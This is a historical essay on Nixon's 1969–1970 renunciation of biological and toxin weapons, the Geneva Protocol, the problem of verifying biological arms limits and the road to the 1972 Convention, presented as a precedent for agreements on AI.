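# The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention: unilateral renunciation, missing verification and the precedent for AI

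## Biological weapons and their control before 1969

The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention is a treaty whose members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile weapons made from disease organisms or natural poisons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and has been in force since 26 March 1975. In November 1969, the United States announced that it would give up its biological weapons whether or not other states did the same. The Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a member.

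People who debate limits on artificial intelligence cite this history because they face similar questions about whether one company or state achieves anything by holding back alone, and how useful an agreement is if nobody can check compliance. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses the 1969 decision as one of three case studies of unilateral arms control initiatives, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reviews the Convention alongside other arms control agreements. The policy institute CEPA, writing about negotiated limits on AI, points out that biology's peaceful uses make it hard to design controls on biological weapons without restricting too much.

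### Organisms, toxins and chemicals

A biological weapon is a living microorganism, a virus or a toxin prepared for hostile use, together with its means of delivery. Microorganisms and viruses do harm by infecting a person, animal or plant. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, adopt a definition under which biological agents "depend for their effects on their ability to multiply" inside the victim. A toxin is a poison made by a living organism, such as botulinum toxin, which comes from a bacterium. It is not alive, so it cannot multiply or spread from one victim to the next.

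In that respect a toxin behaves like a chemical weapon, which is a poisonous chemical, such as mustard gas or a nerve agent, used to harm people by its direct action on the body. Definitions therefore differ on whether toxins count as biological weapons. The definition that Grunden and Tuovinen adopt would exclude them, while the U.S. Army (2009), in the redacted release of a history it compiled in 1977, includes them. The Convention covers both organisms and toxins.

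Nerve agents and diseases differ as weapons mainly in how soon they take effect. Nerve agents act very quickly, so the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the American president on defence and foreign policy, described them in October 1969 as weapons for the battlefield. An infection has an incubation period, the interval between exposure and the first symptoms, and Grunden and Tuovinen put the delay in a large attack at days or even weeks. A commander therefore cannot use a disease to stop an advance the same day. The Council's staff also thought that a country would need so long to recognise a biological attack, prepare a reply in kind and wait for it to take effect that the reply would probably achieve no military objective.

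The delay is much less of a drawback in an attack on a city. The inhabitants stay where they are, few have masks or the right vaccination, and the attack may go unnoticed until the hospitals fill. The staff summary estimated that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles and classed the lethal agents as "purely anti-population weapons".

Accounts differ on how controllable such weapons were. The Council's staff called them relatively uncontrollable and relatively unreliable, since nobody could confidently confine the effects even to a large target area. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on these weapons, disagreed in *Biological warfare* (2000), a review for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. He wrote that the agents had behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions in American field trials, and that none in the American stockpile could have set off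 a wider epidemic because none passed from person to person. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "control", which can refer to contagion or to the accuracy of the original attack. Tucker's argument is stronger on contagion between people, but the Army's own assessment contradicts him on accuracy. Its history gives a lack of assured control as the main reason the military did not consider biological weapons useful, and it records worries about spread, unpredictable effects and lasting environmental harm even for some agents meant only to incapacitate.

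### The American programme as it stood in 1969

The US programme began in 1942, when Secretary of War Henry Stimson told President Roosevelt that biological warfare was "dirty business" but that the country had to be prepared for it. Fear of Germany drove the early work. In December 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, reported signs that the Germans might be planning to use biological weapons, and the Army stepped up its effort. The United States could not observe the German programme and overestimated it. According to Tucker, German research remained minor and never produced a practical weapon.

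The Korean War brought a second expansion, including a production plant that cost about $90 million. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes the three sites the work relied on by the late 1960s: a research and development laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air testing ground at Dugway in Utah, and a factory at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas that made the agents and filled the munitions. According to the Army's figures, annual funding fell from $38 million in fiscal year 1966 to $31 million in 1969, as the Vietnam War absorbed more of the defence budget and disarmament talks gathered pace at the United Nations.

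The agents were classed by the effect the military wanted. Tucker lists two lethal bacteria, those of anthrax and tularaemia, and three organisms intended to incapacitate people without killing most of them. There was also one lethal toxin and one incapacitating toxin. A separate stock of plant diseases, chiefly of wheat and rice, was meant to destroy an enemy's harvest.

The arsenal's size depends on how it is measured. Tucker describes large volumes of agent, whereas the Army's history describes limited stocks. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a guide to declassified papers, cites a 1970 inventory that lists 220 pounds of anthrax and a December 1969 memorandum that lists 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. The country's chemical stockpile at the time came to about 30,000 tons, but weight is a poor basis for comparison because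 a far smaller quantity of a living agent can cause harm over the same area. More importantly, all biological agents decay, so the government had to replenish its stocks every year. Its lasting capability therefore lay much more in the Pine Bluff factory and the knowledge of the staff at Fort Detrick than in the stockpile itself.

Accounts of the period usually describe American biological weapons doctrine as deterrence and retaliation in kind, which is accurate for the first years. During the Second World War, the policy was to use such weapons only in retaliation, and President Truman confirmed it in February 1950. That June, a Pentagon advisory committee urged the government to drop the restriction. Secretary of Defense George Marshall approved the committee's other recommendations on biological warfare, but not that one.

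In February 1956 the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, told a Communist Party congress that future wars would involve chemical and biological weapons. President Eisenhower ended the restriction a few weeks later, in March, by approving a policy of being prepared to use both in a general war wherever they would make American forces more effective. The president kept the decision on whether to use them. In 1958 the government extended the policy to limited wars.

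American spokesmen began to speak of no first use of lethal agents in the mid-1960s. Wright (1990) suggests in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* that this may have been a response to criticism of the herbicides and tear gas that American forces were using in Vietnam. In a paper of October 1969, the National Security Council's staff wrote that the country had clearly renounced first use of lethal biological weapons. They found policy on incapacitating and anticrop agents "uncertain and undefined", and the president could still authorise first use of these. They also complained that the government had no coherent policy on chemical and biological warfare. The doctrine that the United States was about to abandon was therefore less settled than the phrase "retaliation in kind" implies. The staff also saw little military value in it, because lethal agents would probably be redundant in a war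 that was already nuclear.

### What the field trials showed

Much of the evidence that cities were vulnerable came from trials with simulants, organisms or powders that testers use in place of a weapon agent and judge not to cause disease. A committee had warned the Pentagon in 1948 that biological agents were well suited to sabotage and that the United States was particularly exposed to it. The Army ran its first large test of a populated area at San Francisco Bay in September 1950. In June 1966 it ran trials in three subway lines in mid-Manhattan. Its analysts converted the results into figures for a real agent and concluded that a covert attack at peak hours could expose large numbers of people to infectious doses.

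The Army could use simulants to estimate where particles would travel and how many people would probably breathe them in, but not how many would fall ill, because it did not know well how quickly living agents lose strength in the open air. The military therefore also tested live agents away from populated areas. In a 1964 series in the mid-Pacific, it used caged monkeys as targets, and Tucker believes the results demonstrated that biological attacks on the populations of entire cities were feasible.

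The people who breathed the simulants in the city trials did not know about the tests. The Army maintained that scientific and medical experts considered the materials totally harmless. That claim now looks doubtful, since Grunden and Tuovinen include one of the bacteria released at San Francisco in their table of organisms considered for biological warfare or terrorism.

### Other countries' programmes

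Japan had gone furthest in practice. From 1932 the army physician Shiro Ishii built up Unit 731, a secret establishment in occupied Manchuria that experimented on prisoners and villagers and caused outbreaks of plague in Chinese towns in 1940. Defeat ended the programme in 1945, and American intelligence officers then gave Ishii immunity from prosecution in exchange for his data. Britain had started offensive work in 1934 and Canada in 1940, and both shared information with the Americans during the war. Britain gave up its offensive programme in the 1950s. French research before the war was inconclusive. The Soviet programme, begun in 1928, was still running, although the US government knew little about it.

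In 1969 the National Security Council's staff knew of no country that considered biological weapons an important part of its security. But they acknowledged that intelligence on these weapons was very limited and that almost any industrial nation could produce the agents.

### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, already prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It came out of a meeting in Geneva where governments discussed supervision of the arms trade. According to NTI, an American non-profit organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas for use in war, France suggested a ban on using it, and Poland asked that the text also cover bacteriological methods.

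The 1925 Geneva Protocol does not prohibit a state from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and it has no provision for verification. Its parties "agree to be bound as between themselves". The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) explains that under this clause a party has no obligation to an enemy that has not joined, or to a colony or an insurgent group, and may answer a violation with the same weapons.

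Many governments spelled out this right to retaliate when they ratified. According to an American government paper that Kissinger (1970), then national security adviser, circulated that February, the 84 parties had made 39 such reservations, including those of Britain, France and the Soviet Union. The Protocol thus worked as an agreement not to strike first. A government could sign it and keep a full arsenal without breaking any rule, and reserving the right to retaliate even gave it an argument for having one.

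The United States had signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but had not ratified it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States and Japan were the only great powers still outside the Protocol when the Second World War began. The United States still had not joined by 1969, and the Vietnam War made joining harder because most governments held that the Protocol banned the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using there.

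### Dual use and the steps of verification

Biological equipment, knowledge and research are dual use, meaning that they can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. This complicates a ban on possession, which the Protocol had avoided, far more than a ban on use. At the end of the Second World War the US Army closed its new weapons plant in Indiana and sold it to the drug maker Pfizer for commercial use, and in the 1960s Pfizer grew a rice pathogen for the Army under contract. Defensive and offensive work also overlap. Stimson had told Roosevelt in 1942 that "no proper defense can be prepared without a thorough study of means of offense". An outsider who finds a laboratory working on a dangerous microbe therefore still has to learn what the work is for.

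Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties are keeping an agreement. It normally starts with declarations, in which each state lists what it holds and where. Monitoring by satellites, cameras, seals and trade records then provides ongoing evidence to check against the list. Inspectors also visit sites to look, count and take samples. Somebody has to judge whether the evidence shows a breach, and governments have to decide how to respond if it does.

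North Korea went from declaring its nuclear material to being referred to the United Nations Security Council in about a year. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, it declared its material to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992, including a small amount of plutonium. The agency's inspectors took samples, and the results did not match North Korea's account of how it had made the plutonium. Satellite photographs pointed to two more sites, which North Korea refused to open. In April 1993 the agency's board declared it in breach and referred the case to the Security Council. The agency had detected the breach, but the response did not stop North Korea from building a bomb years later.

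The inspectors succeeded because plutonium production requires distinctive plants and leaves traces that a laboratory can date. Inspectors have much less to measure in biology. The equipment looks like that used to make vaccines or beer, and a state can destroy a stock of organisms and grow it again, so counting stocks proves little. In 1961, after a Senate subcommittee had taken an interest in disarmament, the Pentagon studied the question and concluded that, at least until 1970, no inspection procedure or combination of them would give a high level of assurance against militarily significant cheating on a biological arms limit. The Pentagon was not a neutral judge, since it was about to enlarge its own programme that year. But its finding matched the view of the National Security Council's staff, who eight years later called the threat from abroad "unclear, undefined and undetectable".

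## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969

### Accidents and Vietnam

The accidents that drew public attention to chemical and biological weapons in the late 1960s involved chemicals. In March 1968 a nerve agent test at Dugway went wrong, and sheep died on grazing land north of the site. Tucker put the number at 3,000 in his review for Issues in Science and Technology and at 6,000 in his later study with Mahan. In July 1969 nerve agent leaked at an American depot on Okinawa, a Japanese island that the United States still governed, and sickened about two dozen Americans. News of the leak revealed that the United States was storing chemical weapons there while Japan was pressing for the island's return.

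The war in Vietnam brought steadier criticism. American forces sprayed herbicides to clear cover and destroy crops, and used large amounts of tear gas. The government had first justified the gas as a humane way to control riots. By October 1969 the National Security Council's staff conceded that troops had gone well beyond that justification and were using the gas together with high explosives and other lethal weapons.

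None of this involved disease, but officials used a single abbreviation, CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, and critics attacked the two together. A scandal over nerve agent or disgust at germ weapons could therefore damage both programmes.

### The review that Laird asked for

On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, wrote to Kissinger that he was concerned about the structure of the weapons programmes, the policy behind them and the government's public position. He asked for an immediate review. Kissinger agreed, and on 23 May he advised Nixon to order one, citing the uncertainty of American policy and growing public concern.

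Kissinger (1969) ordered the review on 28 May in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (NSSM 59). He told the agencies to examine the threat from abroad, the circumstances in which the United States might use chemical and biological agents, the aims of research, where to draw the line between lethal and non-lethal agents, and whether to ratify the Geneva Protocol. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, under Ronald Spiers of the State Department, had until 5 September to complete the work.

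The President's Science Advisory Committee finished its own study that summer. According to Wampler, it recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy the existing stocks and keep none in future. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed the recommendations in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October. He also wanted wide publicity for any decision to stop, because he thought years of inconsistent policy had created a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

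The Defense Department found it harder to reach a view. It produced two contradictory papers on biological weapons, and its contribution to the review arrived late, so Kissinger had to extend the deadline to 5 October. The document summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* also show that Laird followed the work closely. In August he told the assistant secretary handling the Pentagon's contribution that he wanted to be consulted on the main policy papers, and added by hand that he had requested the study and was "most interested in it".

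In August, before the review ended, Laird halted the production of biological agents until Nixon had decided. The halt meant that if Nixon did nothing, the arsenal would run down for lack of yearly replenishment, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, would need a new decision to restore it.

On 30 October a review group under Kissinger spent 90 minutes on the committee's draft, which listed eleven issues. According to the National Security Council's minutes, he asked for three headings instead: biological warfare, chemical warfare, and the Geneva Protocol, including the problem of tear gas and herbicides. Treating biological weapons separately meant the government could decide on them without first agreeing about nerve agents or Vietnam.

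### The options and the arguments

Officials considered three choices for biological weapons. The United States could keep a full capability, including lethal agents; keep only incapacitating agents; or give up the weapons and keep a research and development programme, either for both offence and defence or for defence alone. Offensive research would include mass production and new munitions, while a defensive programme would concentrate on warning devices, protection and medical treatment.

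The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) went to the Council on 10 November. Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014) reprints the paper's arguments for and against each choice, along with the minutes of the meeting that followed.

Supporters of keeping lethal biological weapons argued that they could help deter other countries from using them. They also regarded the weapons as a cheap hedge against technological surprise, and pointed out that the United States could not rebuild production and delivery systems within the likely warning time. Opponents replied that the area an attack would affect was uncertain, and that the country did not need lethal biological weapons to deter a biological attack on its cities because it had nuclear weapons.

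Supporters of the incapacitating agents imagined using them before an amphibious landing, against troops behind the front, or to capture a position with fewer deaths than conventional weapons would cause. In all these cases the United States would be striking first, which most governments, including most American allies, would consider illegal. An enemy whose soldiers fell sick might also retaliate before learning whether the disease was lethal. The Council's staff thought such agents offered an advantage only against an unprepared opponent that could not escalate, by which they meant forces in the "third world".

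Supporters of the chemical arsenal warned that giving it up unilaterally would remove a "major bargaining lever" for arms control, but nobody listed that as a reason to keep biological weapons. One reason the committee gave against biological weapons was that they limited American flexibility in supporting arms control agreements. Officials evidently did not think the Soviet Union would concede much to get the biological arsenal eliminated.

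By the end of October, Laird's office and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs supported defensive research only. The Council's staff judged that a full capability would do unacceptable political damage and bring no military advantage to offset it. On 17 November Kissinger recommended the same option to Nixon. That evening Laird told him by telephone that people could support biological research but nobody could support biological warfare.

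### The meeting of 18 November

The Council met in the Cabinet Room the next afternoon for an hour and three quarters. Nixon opened by calling the matter "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, could not add much, and the talking paper for his briefing described American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions as very limited.

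General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the weapons. He thought they were mainly valuable as a deterrent, and that if deterrence failed, they would give the United States a modest ability to respond in kind. Without them, it would have to answer a biological attack with a massive conventional response or risk a nuclear exchange by using nuclear weapons. The stocks were small, "in terms of pounds, not tons", and agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year. The Pine Bluff factory could start production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. Finally, the United States had no good way to verify what its enemies possessed.

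Wheeler's strongest argument was about time. If a country destroys a capability and later needs it, rebuilding takes time, and he had estimated how long. But the argument depended on the United States needing the weapons. DuBridge pointed out that an infection might take two weeks to appear, and that a biological reply might take another two. No one in the room described a war in which an American biological attack, a month after the enemy's, would have changed the result.

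If the United States could not tell whether the Soviet Union had biological weapons, it had reason to worry. But that uncertainty was a better argument for vaccines, detectors and more intelligence work than for keeping American biological weapons. The Council's staff had already warned that the country might fail to detect a clandestine attack or identify the attacker, and it could not use a stock of anthrax to retaliate against an unknown attacker. If the attacker was known and the attack was large, the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. All the agencies already wanted more emphasis on defence.

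Laird rejected the claim that biological weapons had any deterrent quality. He wanted to renounce them but continue immunisation and research. He was more concerned about the chemical arsenal. He said that grouping the two together was "a bad trap", because people who opposed biological warfare then opposed chemical warfare as well. He said the country was close to losing a chemical capability that it needed for deterrence.

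Wheeler softened his position later in the meeting. He said the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and wanted a minimal defensive research programme, which was close to Laird's proposal. William Rogers, the secretary of state, remarked that there was not really much disagreement.

Much of the remaining discussion was about tear gas and how to present the decision. Nixon was willing to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate without a formal reservation, as long as the government made its own interpretation clear. "We need tear gas and will use it," he said. He asked for a simple statement within 48 hours and wanted it to present the decision as an example of "the right leadership" that also kept national security in mind. Kissinger suggested that he reflect for a day before the government issued the formal orders.

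### What Nixon renounced and what he kept

Nixon announced his decisions on 25 November. Wampler places the announcement at Fort Detrick, but Tucker and Mahan place it at the White House, and the record of the day supports them. Nixon held a breakfast there for members of Congress and then spoke to the press. His written statement committed the United States to renounce "lethal biological agents and weapons, and all other methods of biological warfare". This covered retaliation as well as first use, and included incapacitating agents and plant diseases.

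In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued the same day, the National Security Council instructed the agencies to restrict the biological programme to research and development for defensive purposes, though this still allowed some study of offensive uses. Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks, and Nixon did not make their destruction depend on a treaty. Neither text dealt with toxins, which Nixon renounced the following February. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines the two decisions together and some of their unintended consequences.

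The United States kept its chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack and to retaliate if one came, and promised not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first. Stocks in West Germany could stay, but the government was already planning to remove those on Okinawa. Nixon promised to submit the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, but with an American interpretation under which it did not prohibit tear gas or herbicides in war, so troops in Vietnam could go on using both.

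| Weapon or activity | Decision of 25 November 1969 |
|---|---|
| Lethal and incapacitating biological weapons | Renounced for any use, including retaliation |
| Existing biological stocks | Laird to recommend how to dispose of them |
| Biological research | Defensive purposes only |
| Lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons | No first use; retaliation still allowed |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Not covered by the renunciation |

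Nixon set no conditions for the Soviet Union, gave it no deadline to follow, and did not threaten to resume production if it refused. He could have tried to bargain, since the Soviet Union had proposed a ban on chemical and biological weapons at the United Nations that autumn, and Rogers had discussed it with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. But that proposal also covered chemical weapons, which the United States wanted to keep. Nixon instead endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty that dealt only with biological weapons. He said he hoped to contribute to peace "by the examples we set today".

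He also assured the public that an enemy who ignored these restraints would not take the country by surprise, because American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes. This was the weakest part of the statement. Only a week earlier, Helms had very little to report to the Council on the Soviet programme, and the first annual review of the new policy, in February 1971, still found the intelligence on Soviet and Chinese work inadequate. The country's protection came from its nuclear arsenal and whatever defences its remaining research could provide.

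The renunciation was legally a presidential order, so Nixon or a successor could have reversed it with another. But as Wheeler had described, once the government had destroyed the stocks and given up the factory, producing a usable arsenal would have taken years, and other countries would have had time to notice.

### Why Nixon did it

Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so historians have had to infer the reasons from the papers and other people's recollections. The reason best supported by the documents is that the weapons had little military value. The science advisers, the Council's staff and Laird had all concluded that they did little for a country with nuclear arms, and even Wheeler's defence of them was half-hearted. This explains why the decision was easy, but not why Nixon announced it so prominently when he could have let the programme shrink quietly,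 as it was already doing under Laird's production halt.

Nixon publicly justified the decision by citing the weapons' unpredictability and the danger of global epidemics. These reasons are hard to reconcile with the evidence from the field trials. Tucker, who considered the American agents neither unpredictable nor contagious, called them "demonstrably false". According to a footnote in the interagency committee's own report, test results suggested that the agents could be controlled in non-strategic attacks.

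Tucker's verdict is a little too severe. DuBridge told the Council that nobody knew how an agent would spread and that he was unsure about epidemics, so at least one senior scientist shared the doubts Nixon expressed. Still, the weapons were of little use to the United States because it could already attack whole cities with nuclear weapons. A government without nuclear weapons might look at the trial results and want a biological arsenal.

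Some historians have suggested that Nixon wanted to discourage what Tucker calls a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this account, the renunciation was partly meant to mislead poorer countries into thinking biological weapons were not worth having. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the government's arms control agency, had argued for years that the United States, which could afford expensive weapons, had nothing to gain from a cheap one that anybody could build. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, recorded when he was 94, he recalled asking, on a 1963 visit to Fort Detrick, why the Army made anthrax spores. His guide said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons, which Meselson thought was the best possible reason to stop.

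The argument is good, but there is little evidence that it influenced Nixon. It is not among the committee's reasons for and against a biological capability, or in the minutes of 18 November. Kissinger may have made it to Nixon privately, and officials who hoped to mislead other countries about the weapons' value would have had reason not to write the plan down. But an explanation that predicts an absence of evidence is difficult to test, and the written record supports other motives much better.

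One motive was to protect the chemical arsenal. Laird said so openly at the meeting, and Nixon agreed that the government had mixed up chemical and biological weapons and should separate them. The first instruction in the decision memorandum abolished the term CBW. When agencies kept using it, Laird complained in a memorandum of 9 December and insisted that the United States did not have a biological warfare capability, although it had not yet destroyed its stocks. The administration hoped that giving up the part of the programme that was hardest to defend would make the rest easier to keep. Mauroni thinks this failed, because Congress continued to treat the two together and the plans to modernise chemical weapons ran into serious difficulty.

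Tucker adds that the announcement may have been meant to deflect criticism of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. The careful exceptions for both are consistent with that motive. If so, it had limited success, since in December DuBridge was still urging Kissinger to find a policy that would answer critics of herbicide and tear gas use in the war.

Nixon's concern for his image is also well documented. He asked for a statement that showed leadership, and Wampler also cites the diary of H. R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff. According to the diary, Nixon had Kissinger explain to the staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved such a result because he lacked the confidence of the public and of world leaders. This concern helps explain the timing and the publicity. It is less useful for explaining why Nixon chose biological weapons, except that renouncing them let him make a dramatic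 gesture while giving up very little militarily.

Meselson's personal influence is the hardest to measure. He and Kissinger became friends at Harvard, where they ate lunch in the same building and attended the same arms control seminar. Meselson recalled that they ran into each other at Boston airport after Nixon had chosen Kissinger as national security adviser. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson also gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and Kissinger later told him the book had made a strong impression on the president.

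These memories are more than half a century old, and the interview contains errors, such as crediting Ronald Reagan with proposing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in this period. Accounts of the papers also differ. Meselson stressed the danger of a cheap weapon, while Wampler describes studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol that circulated privately that September. There is no reason to doubt that Meselson had Kissinger's attention, but Nixon would probably have reached the same decision without Meselson. Laird had requested the review, the president's own science advisers had recommended renunciation, and nearly every agency had agreed to it before the Council met. Meselson's influence is easier to trace in the decision on toxins three months later.

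## Toxins, defensive research and the limits of the renunciation, 1970–1975

### The gap in the November decision

Toxins did not fit neatly into either of the categories, chemical and biological, that Nixon had separated in November 1969. They act like chemicals, but at the time the only practical way to obtain them in quantity was to grow or harvest the organisms that make them. Meselson (1970) pointed out in *What Policy for Toxins?* that a report by the UN secretary-general treated toxins as chemicals, while American military writings had until recently treated them as biological agents. The November review had not settled the matter, so nobody could say for certain whether Nixon had renounced botulinum toxin.

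Nixon's statement limited research on bacteria to defensive work, but it was unclear whether that limit also covered the toxins bacteria produce. According to Tucker and Mahan, scientists at Fort Detrick took advantage of this by rewriting research proposals around toxins. On 16 December 1969 the New York Times reported that government agencies disagreed over how to classify toxins under the statement. The Pentagon prepared a talking paper about the article, and the State Department lists that paper among its records.

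The toxin programme was small. Two days after the article, Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff described it to Kissinger in a memorandum, which Wampler summarises. Besides the botulinum cartridges, the military had a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin and very small research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin deserved further research. Guhin told Kissinger that the United States was producing toxins only for research and development, and that the real issue was how useful toxins were as chemical weapons.

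Kissinger then ordered a wider review in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*. He asked the agencies to report by 16 January 1970 on toxins' production methods, military usefulness and effect on the US international position.

### The three options

The agencies offered three policies. The United States could keep the right to make and stockpile any toxin. It could give up toxins grown from organisms but keep the option of making them by chemical synthesis. Or it could give up all toxins, however they were made, and do only defensive research. None of these policies would have allowed first use, because Nixon had already ruled out first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals. The agencies were deciding whether to retaliate with toxins and whether to keep the factories needed to do so.

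In his interview with Statecraft, Meselson recalled that the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins, Laird wanted to keep the synthetic ones and the State Department wanted to keep none. He remembered that Kissinger had drafted a paper in favour of the compromise. He guessed that Kissinger needed Laird's help on other issues and did not want to fight him over this one.

Nixon's science adviser also supported the compromise in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)* (DuBridge, 1970). He expected it to satisfy most critics, since the military would no longer need biological production facilities at Pine Bluff. Under it, the Defense Department could still develop synthetic toxins later. DuBridge thought that banning those as well would achieve little more and might cause confusion about which chemicals the government had banned.

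The compromise could also cause confusion, because the same poison would be legal or illegal depending on how it was made. Meselson pointed out that the method of production would be hard to establish after an attack.

In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)* (1970), Gerard Smith recommended that the United States give up all toxins. It already had nerve agents for retaliation, and he saw no persuasive case for adding toxins. He argued that keeping them would damage the credibility of the November announcement and make it harder to win support for the British draft treaty, and that it might encourage other countries to take an interest in toxins. He assured Kissinger that a ban on synthetic toxins would not stop the United States from insisting on separate negotiations over chemical weapons, with whatever verification it wanted.

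Meselson sent Kissinger a more detailed military argument on 20 January. He reasoned that soldiers with good protective equipment would suffer few casualties from nerve agents, so the main value of retaliating with such agents was to force enemy troops into cumbersome suits that slowed them down. Toxins do not pass through the skin, so the troops would need only masks. A toxin attack over a large area would kill many unprotected civilians but barely hinder the soldiers.

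Toxin munitions might eventually weigh less than the nerve agent munitions needed to cover the same area, but Meselson thought the weight saved was unimportant. He estimated that large chemical operations in Europe would take tens of tons of nerve agent munitions a day, while American forces in Vietnam were using thousands of tons of munitions a day. He was more worried, as he had been about germ weapons, that poorer countries would copy a cheap American weapon. As far as he knew, no state had a working toxin weapon, and he thought toxins might tempt even governments unwilling to face condemnation for using germs.

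### Why Nixon chose the full ban

On 14 February 1970 the White House announced that the United States renounced all toxin weapons, whether the toxins were grown or synthesised. One reason it gave was that a plant making toxins in quantity would look much like a plant making biological agents. If the United States kept running such plants, other governments could not tell whether it was making only toxins.

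If the United States had honestly given up biological weapons but kept toxins, foreign observers would still have seen a guarded biological factory at Pine Bluff and would have had to trust the Americans about what it made. Observers can tell that a factory is closed much more easily than they can tell that it makes only a permitted product. Giving up toxins, which had little value as weapons, therefore made sense because it made the larger promise easier to believe.

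Meselson had similarly argued that if the military developed toxin weapons, the government could not open up Fort Detrick or convert Pine Bluff to civilian use. Without such weapons, he said, it could do defensive research with little or no secrecy. Supporters of biological weapons in other countries would then lose what he called the "time-honored argument" that the other side was making them.

This reasoning is strong against keeping all toxins but weaker against DuBridge's compromise because, as he had noted, a country that only synthesised toxins would not need a biological factory. Verification therefore does not fully explain why Nixon went further than his science adviser recommended.

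According to Meselson, Nixon was thinking of his own credibility when he made the decision on toxins. In a section on the president's authority, Meselson's paper quoted the judgment in a Washington Post editorial of 9 January that Nixon could "scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism". Meselson recalled that Nixon made the decision at his retreat in Key Biscayne, Florida, after Kissinger had spent part of the evening trying to find the paper. Kissinger later told Meselson that the section on authority was the only one that had mattered to Nixon, and that nobody cared much about toxins anyway.

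The story is old and second-hand, and in the interview Meselson misremembered the editorial as a complaint that Nixon had renounced nerve gas, which he had not. But the paper confirms that Kissinger received the argument, and Smith had separately warned him about credibility. The explanation also fits the circumstances. The United States had almost no toxin programme to give up, and Nixon risked losing the great deal of praise he had received in November.

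The formal order followed on 20 February. The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Toxins* (NSDM 44, 1970) ended the production and stockpiling of toxins for offensive use and limited military research on them to defensive purposes.

### Research into "offensive aspects"

Neither renunciation defined what counted as defensive. The National Security Council's secret directive of November 1969, NSDM 35, listed immunisation and safety measures as examples, followed by "et cetera". It also permitted research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where the agencies needed it to work out what defences the country required. Nixon's public statement the same day mentioned only defensive research.

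The exception made sense because, as Stimson had explained in 1942, defence requires some study of offence. For example, scientists may need a sample of an agent to test a detector, and the results may also help someone who wants to use it as a weapon.

On 30 October 1969, Kissinger's review group asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research. The options paper that went to the Council in November classed mass production and new munitions as offensive. The Council did not include this distinction in the directive or set a limit on quantities. It left each agency to judge whether its own research was necessary for defence.

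The directive did provide for supervision, all of it inside the government. Laird and the Office of Science and Technology were to develop controls and safety measures, and a committee of senior officials would review the research every year. The first review, the NSC Under Secretaries Committee's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971), included a request for further studies before the next one. One was to determine what the country needed to deter or respond to a chemical or biological attack. The committee put the Defense Department in the lead, although the department also ran the research programme. According to Wampler, Kissinger's staff worried early on about getting detailed information on the classified projects.

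Foreign governments had much less information. Wampler believes that the room left for offensive studies helped convince the Soviet Union that the United States had never given up its weapons. This is plausible, although Soviet officials also had a motive to believe it, because they had their own biological weapons programme. The question of where defence ends came up again in 2001, when journalists revealed secret American biodefence projects.

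### Destroying the stocks

The government first had to find out what it had, so on 9 January 1970 the Pentagon told the six laboratories at Fort Detrick to list all their biological agents and munitions. It added toxins in later messages. A Pentagon official described the process in 1975 to the Church Committee, Frank Church's Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies. Meanwhile, a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee (1970) sought advice about the research installations the military no longer needed.

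The Army destroyed the stocks in 1971 and 1972, and other countries had no right to check. An observer could have confirmed that the Army had destroyed a particular batch. To confirm that nothing remained, he would also have needed a reliable figure for the original stock, which only the Americans had. Scientists working on defences also had a legitimate reason to keep samples, from which they could have grown a new stock.

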